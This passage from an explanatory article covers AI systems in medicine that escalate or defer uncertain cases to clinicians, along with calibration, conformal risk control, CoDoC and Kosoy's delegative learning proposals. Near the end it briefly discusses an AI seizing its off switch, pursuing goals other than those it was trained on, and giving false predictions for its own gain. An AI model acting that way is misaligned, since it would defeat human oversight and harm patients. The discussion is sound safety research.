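Hiding the bad predictions undid most of the damage to accuracy, but the clinicians still made fewer unnecessary diagnoses and missed more real ones than they had before. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments, about 35%, was statistically significant.

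Accuracy alone doesn't show how this could affect patients. In 100 cases where the condition is present and 100 where it is absent, clinicians without AI miss 39 conditions and make 27 false diagnoses, for a total of 66 mistakes. Clinicians whose AI defers miss 46 and make 21 false diagnoses, for a total of 67. If a missed condition is five times as bad as a false diagnosis, total harm rises from 222 units to 251, or by 13%, when clinicians use the AI that defers.

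Perhaps clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The AI still showed its predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the one it withheld. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue might explain some of the change.

The rule for deferring must use the human's accuracy after the AI has handed over a case, which may differ from the same person's recorded accuracy before the AI was introduced.

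### What radiologists do with an AI's probabilities

In a 2023 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various problems were. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

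The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading, so they counted the same evidence twice.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should be decided by either a human alone or the AI alone, and few by a human with the AI's help. This supports having the AI escalate cases when it is unsure, rather than showing everyone a probability.

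This doesn't obviously count against error flags. In the Hungarian study and the one by Lehnen and colleagues, the two radiologists reached their own conclusions without seeing the AI's, and the AI then flagged possible errors in only a small share of cases. Occasional flags may be easier to use than a number next to every X-ray, but neither study compared the two.

### Did anyone measure calibration?

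Hardly any of these trials checked whether the system's confidence was calibrated, because most of the systems never gave clinicians a probability that could be compared with the actual frequencies. The radiologist experiment did involve probabilities, but it was mainly about how people use them.

| Study | What determined a flag or handover | Nearest thing to a calibration check |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | Error rates for each colour |
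| Agweyu and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | None, since experts rated the advice |
| Ng and colleagues | A score threshold that suited the workload | Cancers found at two thresholds |
| Lehnen and colleagues | The top score out of 10 | Cancers above and below the threshold |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Thresholds for tagging about 60% and flagging 1.5% | Cancers among tagged and flagged cases |
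| Jabbour and colleagues | The researchers' own selection | None, since they knew the right answers |

The good results in breast screening show that the AI ranked mammograms well and that its threshold was well chosen, but not that its confidence was calibrated. The disappointing trial in Nairobi doesn't show that poor calibration was to blame either, because clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the alerts that reviewers examined.

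A threshold chosen from past cases also has to work on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

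Updating the software can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Such an update would change which women get a second reader, even if a clinic kept the rule "two readers for a 10".

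## Can escalation work without calibrated confidence?

Escalation can work without calibrated confidence, but usually only if someone has another way of knowing how often the system or the human is right. A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers can rank the cases. It can also learn from past outcomes when to escalate, or choose a threshold that limits the average number of mistakes. Learning theorists have proved that an AI can avoid disasters by relying on a human, but the proofs assume the human is good at avoiding danger or at estimating it.

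### Ranking the cases

Suppose a hospital can review 20 of the 200 decisions its physicians make each day. It ranks all 200 by the AI's confidence that the physician is wrong and reviews the top 20. If the AI's confidence were twice as high as it should be for every decision, the same 20 would still be at the top. The hospital therefore needs the AI to discriminate well between right and wrong decisions, but doesn't need its confidence to be calibrated.

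*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* calculates the highest accuracy that any confidence ranking can achieve. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and acts only on the 80% it is most confident about, it would make no mistakes with a perfect ranking. If it acts on 90%, it can be right in at most 80/90, or 89%, of them. Real systems fall short of this limit, partly because they rank some cases in the wrong order. Combining several models can improve the ranking.

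Even the ranking of cases by confidence can become wrong when circumstances change. Doku (2026) proved in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if the AI is never right more often within a range of confidence than above it. In one test, a system predicted film ratings, using the number of past ratings as its measure of confidence. When the ratings to predict came from a later period, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as setting cases aside at random did. The system had plenty of old ratings, but tastes had since changed. A new medical guideline can make an AI's confidence misleading in the same way.

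Ranking also can't determine how many cases the hospital should review. The twentieth decision on the list might have a 40% chance of being wrong during a flu outbreak and a 1% chance on a quiet day. With the earlier threshold of 3% for dangerous mistakes, 20 reviews would be too few during the outbreak and probably too many on the quiet day.

The order of the probabilities isn't even enough to choose the 20 cases if some mistakes are more harmful than others. Suppose the AI gives one decision a 40% chance of being wrong and another a 20% chance, and a mistake would do 10 units of harm in the first case and 30 in the second. By its estimates, the expected harm is 4 units and 6 units, so it sends the second decision to the reviewer first. But if the real probabilities are 30% and 5%, the expected harm is 3 units and 1.5 units, and the reviewer should have received the first decision instead,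 even though the AI put the two probabilities in the right order.

A similar problem arises when the human is better at some cases than others. Suppose a radiologist has time for one of these two X-rays:

| | AI is right | Radiologist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Child's X-ray | 80% | 90% |
| Adult's X-ray | 70% | 60% |

Ranking by the AI's confidence sends her the adult's X-ray, and an average of 1.4 of the two answers are right (0.8 + 0.6). Sending her the child's X-ray instead would raise the average to 1.6 (0.9 + 0.7). The best rule, which Verma and colleagues extended to several experts, compares the AI's probability of being right with each human's. This comparison only makes sense if both probabilities are on the same scale. If the AI overestimated its accuracy by 15 points on each X-ray, it would keep both.

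### Learning from past outcomes

A hospital can also ignore what the AI's confidence is supposed to mean and look at what happened in the past when the AI gave a similar score. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, does this. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe it as an add-on for an existing AI that the hospital can't modify. An earlier preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, gives the details. The method has four steps:

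1. For each past case, collect the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true answer, for example from a biopsy.
2. Sort the cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. Estimate how common each AI score is in each group, smoothing the results so that a few odd cases don't have too much influence.
3. For every possible score, calculate whether the AI or the clinician does better. The designer chooses how much weight to give to missed disease and how much to false alarms.
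4. When a new patient arrives, use the AI's answer if the AI does better at that score, and otherwise defer to the clinician.

With CoDoC, the AI typically decides when its score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides the cases in between. CoDoC does not need the images.

The smoothing in step 2 picks out one pair of cut-offs. A simpler method would try many pairs and keep the one that worked best on past cases. But when few patients have the disease, many pairs work equally well on those cases, and some of them will do badly on new ones.

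In a retrospective test on a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers than the usual two readers with arbitration. (One table in the preprint implies that false positives fell slightly less, from 3.9% of women without cancer to 3.1%, or by about a fifth.) No clinician used CoDoC to treat patients, so the test couldn't show whether clinicians would behave differently once they knew that the AI had passed a case to them, as they did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

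Dvijotham and Cemgil write that training typically takes "just a few hundred examples". The British test used 12,169 mammograms to fit the rule and another 48,586 to choose its settings. The 12,169 included 243 cancers, so a few hundred ordinary screening mammograms would contain only about six. A few hundred cases may be enough where the disease is common, but probably not in screening.

CoDoC also can't help if the AI's score can't be used to identify where the clinician is better. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the score could have helped significantly.

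CoDoC doesn't need calibrated scores because it does much of the calibration itself, using past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. Suppose that in 200 past cases with scores near 0.6, the AI was right in 130 and the clinician in 160. CoDoC would defer such cases to the clinician, and would do the same if their scores had been near 0.3 or 0.9 instead. The rule depends on the two accuracy rates, 65% and 80%, being correct and still holding for new patients. A software update that changes the scores would make the rule unreliable until someone fitted it again.

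The same records could also support error flags. A hospital could take the past cases in which the AI's score was about 0.9 and the clinician saw nothing wrong, and calculate the fraction of those patients who had the disease. That fraction is a calibrated probability that the clinician is wrong in such a case.

### Limiting the average number of mistakes

Conformal methods use past cases to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal risk control, the version best suited to escalation, can limit how often the AI acts on a wrong answer, even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated.

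Suppose a hospital wants the AI to act on a wrong answer in at most 5% of all cases. The hospital checks how many wrong answers each threshold would have let through in 199 past cases that the AI wasn't trained on. It adds one to each count, as if the next case were also a mistake, and divides by 200.

| AI acts if its confidence is at least | Cases it acts on | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1)/200 |
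|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 3 | 2% |
| 80% | 150 | 9 | 5% |
| 70% | 175 | 16 | 8.5% |

The hospital chooses 80%, because that is the lowest of these thresholds that meets the target. In general, with *n* past cases and a target of α, it needs

(wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With fewer than 19 past cases, even a perfect record can't meet a 5% target, so the AI must escalate everything. A 1% target takes at least 99 cases.

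Under the general conditions in *NL2RCtrl* (2026), being more cautious must never increase the loss, and the most cautious setting must always meet the target. Escalation satisfies both, since an AI that escalates everything never acts on a wrong answer. The past cases and the new one must also be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change how probable they are. This last condition fails if the hospital's patients or equipment change.

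The 5% limit covers all cases, including those a human decides, so it doesn't guarantee that 95% of the AI's own decisions are right. In the example, the AI acts on 150 cases and is wrong in 9 of them, or 6%. The limit is also an average, so it may not hold for a particular patient or group. If all the mistakes fell on the 10% of patients who are over 80, the AI could act on wrong answers for half of them and still stay within the limit.

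A low limit on the overall error rate can be useless for a rare disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, an AI that always answers "no" is wrong only 2% of the time. It would meet a 5% limit without escalating anyone, but would miss every patient who has the disease. A hospital that cares about missed cases should set a separate error limit for patients who have the disease.

In *CRC-Router*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. The target was for the system to act on a wrong answer in at most 5% of cases for each finding. The system decided 91.3% of the questions itself and acted on a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on average, compared with 9.2% if it had decided them all. It met the target for every finding except pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the rate was 5.9%.

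If the images were independent, chance would not normally produce a miss this large with about 28,000 test images. But many patients in the collection had several X-rays, so the images provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. On a different collection, with only 2,000 images for setting the thresholds, the system met the target for 9 of 12 findings.

Li and colleagues still needed a good estimate of when the AI would be wrong. They trained a small model to predict the probability of a mistake from the AI's score, the disagreement among five image classifiers, and how unusual the X-ray looked. The guarantee doesn't depend on this model's accuracy, but the number of escalations does. If an AI's right answers can't be distinguished from its wrong ones, it can meet a strict target only by escalating nearly everything.

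Another conformal method lists the answers the AI can't rule out, and the AI is more likely to ask an expert when the list is longer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) used this approach to divide cases between a model and several experts without training a rejector, the component that decides when to defer. Lowering the permitted error rate made the lists longer and gave the experts more work. At intermediate settings, the combined system was more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone.

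These guarantees become harder to keep when the AI learns from the cases it escalates. The reviewed cases are then no longer typical, and each update to the AI can make the old threshold wrong. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) weights past reviews by how relevant they are to the new case and how the system selected them. Its system limits the average risk at every step without assuming that the AI's confidence is calibrated, and it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the methods it was compared with. But it assumes that the human is always right and that new cases keep coming from the same source.

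With a conformal method, the hospital must also choose the target. The self-doubt rule would instead compare the harm of a mistake with the burden of a review in each case, but that requires a calibrated probability.

### Taking only actions an adviser might take

The methods so far all learn from past mistakes, which doesn't help when a single mistake could be fatal and nobody has made it before. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that has to learn how its environment works without falling into a "trap", a state from which it can never recover lost value.

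Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. One earns a point every time, and the other ends the game for good. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it can't safely find out by trying them. An adviser who knows the answer solves the problem, because the agent can let her choose and watch which button she presses.

In each round, Kosoy's agent either acts or lets the adviser act. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the environment works and what the adviser does in each situation. As it learns, it updates their probabilities and discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low. It picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, plans for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks the other remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take that action, the agent lets the adviser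 act instead.

For example, an AI that treats patients might think a new drug is the best choice. If it still considers it possible that the physician never gives this drug to patients with kidney disease, it should let her treat the next patient who has the disease. It doesn't need to know why she would avoid the drug.

Kosoy proved that this agent eventually does almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start, and that it needs little help. If it has to plan 10,000 times as far ahead, the upper bound on its requests for help grows only about 10-fold, and the upper bound on its average loss per round falls to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every situation. It also assumes that the numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions are finite, and that one of the hypotheses is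 true.

Confidence matters here too, because the agent has to decide when a hypothesis is improbable enough to ignore. If it is overconfident, it may discard the one hypothesis under which the drug is fatal. The proof avoids this partly by assuming that the true hypothesis is on the list, but nobody can write such a list for a hospital. Real physicians also make fatal mistakes, so an AI that does only what a physician might do could still kill a patient.

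### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021, Kosoy proposed a weaker standard that allows for a fallible human. Under the Hippocratic principle, an AI should not make things worse than the user would have done alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. (The shadowing proposal was a reply to this idea.)

In the formal version, the shortfall in each world the AI considers possible is how much better the user would have done alone, or zero if the AI does better. A gain in one world therefore can't make up for a loss in another. The average shortfall must stay below a small limit. Suppose two worlds are equally probable, and the AI's help is worth +10 in one and −2 in the other. The AI helps by 4 on average, but the average shortfall is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which may exceed the limit.

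An AI can always satisfy the principle by leaving everything to the user, so the question is whether it can satisfy the principle and still be useful. Kosoy's answer was to have the AI choose among things the user might have done anyway. Byrnes (2021) explains this with an example in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*.

Suppose a user is working on a hard problem and reports a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without a disaster. If she is calibrated about danger, at most 1% of the plans she might follow in that hour are disastrous. The AI samples five plans from its model of what she would do and follows the one it predicts will leave her most optimistic about succeeding.

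The danger is that a disastrous plan might also make her optimistic, perhaps because it impairs her judgement. At worst, the AI picks a disastrous plan whenever there is one among the five. The probability of this is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%,

so the risk is at most 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the AI follows the most promising of five safe plans. More generally, if the AI chooses at random from the best-looking fraction φ of her plans, it can multiply her risk by at most 1/φ. This method is called quantilization.

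Whether the extra risk is worthwhile depends on how much better the AI's choice is than her own plan. Suppose that, without a disaster, she eventually succeeds 60% of the time with her own plan and 70% of the time with the AI's choice. The table shows her overall chance of success in the worst case for the AI's choice.

| Real risk of disaster from her own plan | Her own plan | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
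| 1%, as she reports | 59% | 67% |
| 10% | 54% | 41% |

If her estimate is right, the AI helps. If her real risk is 10%, the risk with five plans can be as high as 41%, and the AI may do much more harm than good even though it judges that it is following the principle. So this scheme needs the human's confidence to be calibrated instead of the AI's. The AI also has to predict well what she would do and how she would feel about the result, though the proof can allow for limited error.

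Asking about only the next hour makes calibration more plausible. Someone working on a very hard problem may expect to fail eventually but still be confident that nothing terrible will happen in the next hour. After the hour, she reports again and the AI repeats the process. Over eight hours, however, a 4.9% hourly risk grows to 33%, compared with 8% for a user who works alone at 1% per hour. The AI's choices therefore have to bring real improvements along the way.

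In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader pointed out that the scheme requires well-calibrated estimates from the human. Kosoy agreed, and said she starts with simplifying assumptions that preserve some of the core difficulty, then relaxes them. The 2021 scheme relaxes the earlier assumption that the human never enters a trap. But the calibration assumption may be hard to relax, because people are often overconfident about danger.

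### Can the AI learn to predict safely?

Byrnes has a different worry, which he holds with low confidence. He thinks the scheme is useful only if the AI can predict the results of the user's ideas better than she can. If she is about to write down a new idea, the AI may need to have already thought of it and worked out its consequences.

Byrnes doubts that an AI could get this good just by updating the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He expects it to need trial and error in its own thinking, rewards for useful thoughts, and plans and subgoals for what to learn next. Such an AI might find that taking control of its off switch would help it keep learning. Byrnes argues that no proof of good performance will work for this kind of AI until researchers deal directly with the inner alignment problem, the risk that an AI ends up pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on.

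Kosoy agreed that an AI would need to direct its own thinking, and said that another part of her work tries to formalise this. But she didn't think this need undermined her approach. She compared the approach to cryptography, where a proof can show that a protocol is secure against every possible attack, within the model's assumptions, without listing the attacks. If an AI provably does well by the chosen standard, and seizing the off switch would count as doing badly, then the proof rules out seizing the switch.

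Kosoy is right that a safety proof doesn't have to name every danger. The disagreement is about whether anyone can prove safety for an AI powerful enough to be useful, and Byrnes reasonably objects that existing proofs cover much simpler learners. A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can check an AI's predictions on thousands of past patients, but this doesn't show that an AI with its own goals would keep predicting honestly once it could gain from a false prediction.

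### Why calibration isn't enough

Even an AI with perfectly calibrated confidence can make bad decisions for its user if its values differ from the user's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies when a person should let an AI decide for her. It considers how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the options and problems it has access to.

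In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box and gives each of the remaining amounts a 50% chance, which is perfectly calibrated.

If Bob wanted what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed only when he learned that it didn't contain the 8. Alice would then get 2.33 on average, so she should let him decide. But suppose opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, even when the remaining amounts are −5 and 3. In the second he opens it only when he knows that it doesn't contain the −5. Alice now gets 1.92 on average, less than she would get by ignoring him. Bob has the same beliefs in both versions but different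 aims.

Herrmann and colleagues proved that a person, Alice, should let an agent make every possible decision for her only if its values match hers almost perfectly and she trusts its beliefs completely. Complete trust means that whenever she learns the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too.

The requirement is much weaker if the agent makes only certain kinds of decision. In another example, an agent gives either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. It always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast, so the agent is badly underconfident. Alice, who would otherwise put the chance at 50%, should still let the agent decide whether to take any single bet on rain. It will turn down some good bets, but on average it never does worse for her than she would alone. She could do even better by learning its record and treating 60%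 as 100%.

Alice can also benefit from using an agent with better options, even if its interests differ somewhat from hers. Suppose she has access to three boxes worth an average of 0.67, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones, with an average of 1.9. If he shares her beliefs and makes the same choices, she can pay him up to about 1.2 per box and still be better off.

For error flags, a difference in aims can look just like a different threshold. Earlier, a mistake that did 50 units of harm justified a second opinion when the physician had at least a 3% chance of being wrong. If a hospital's AI counts only the part of that harm that the hospital has to pay for, say 5 units, its threshold rises to 29%. It won't flag a decision that it correctly gives a 10% chance of being wrong, even though a second opinion would prevent 3.5 units of expected harm to the patient and cost only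 1. A calibration test would not detect this problem, because every probability the AI reports is correct.
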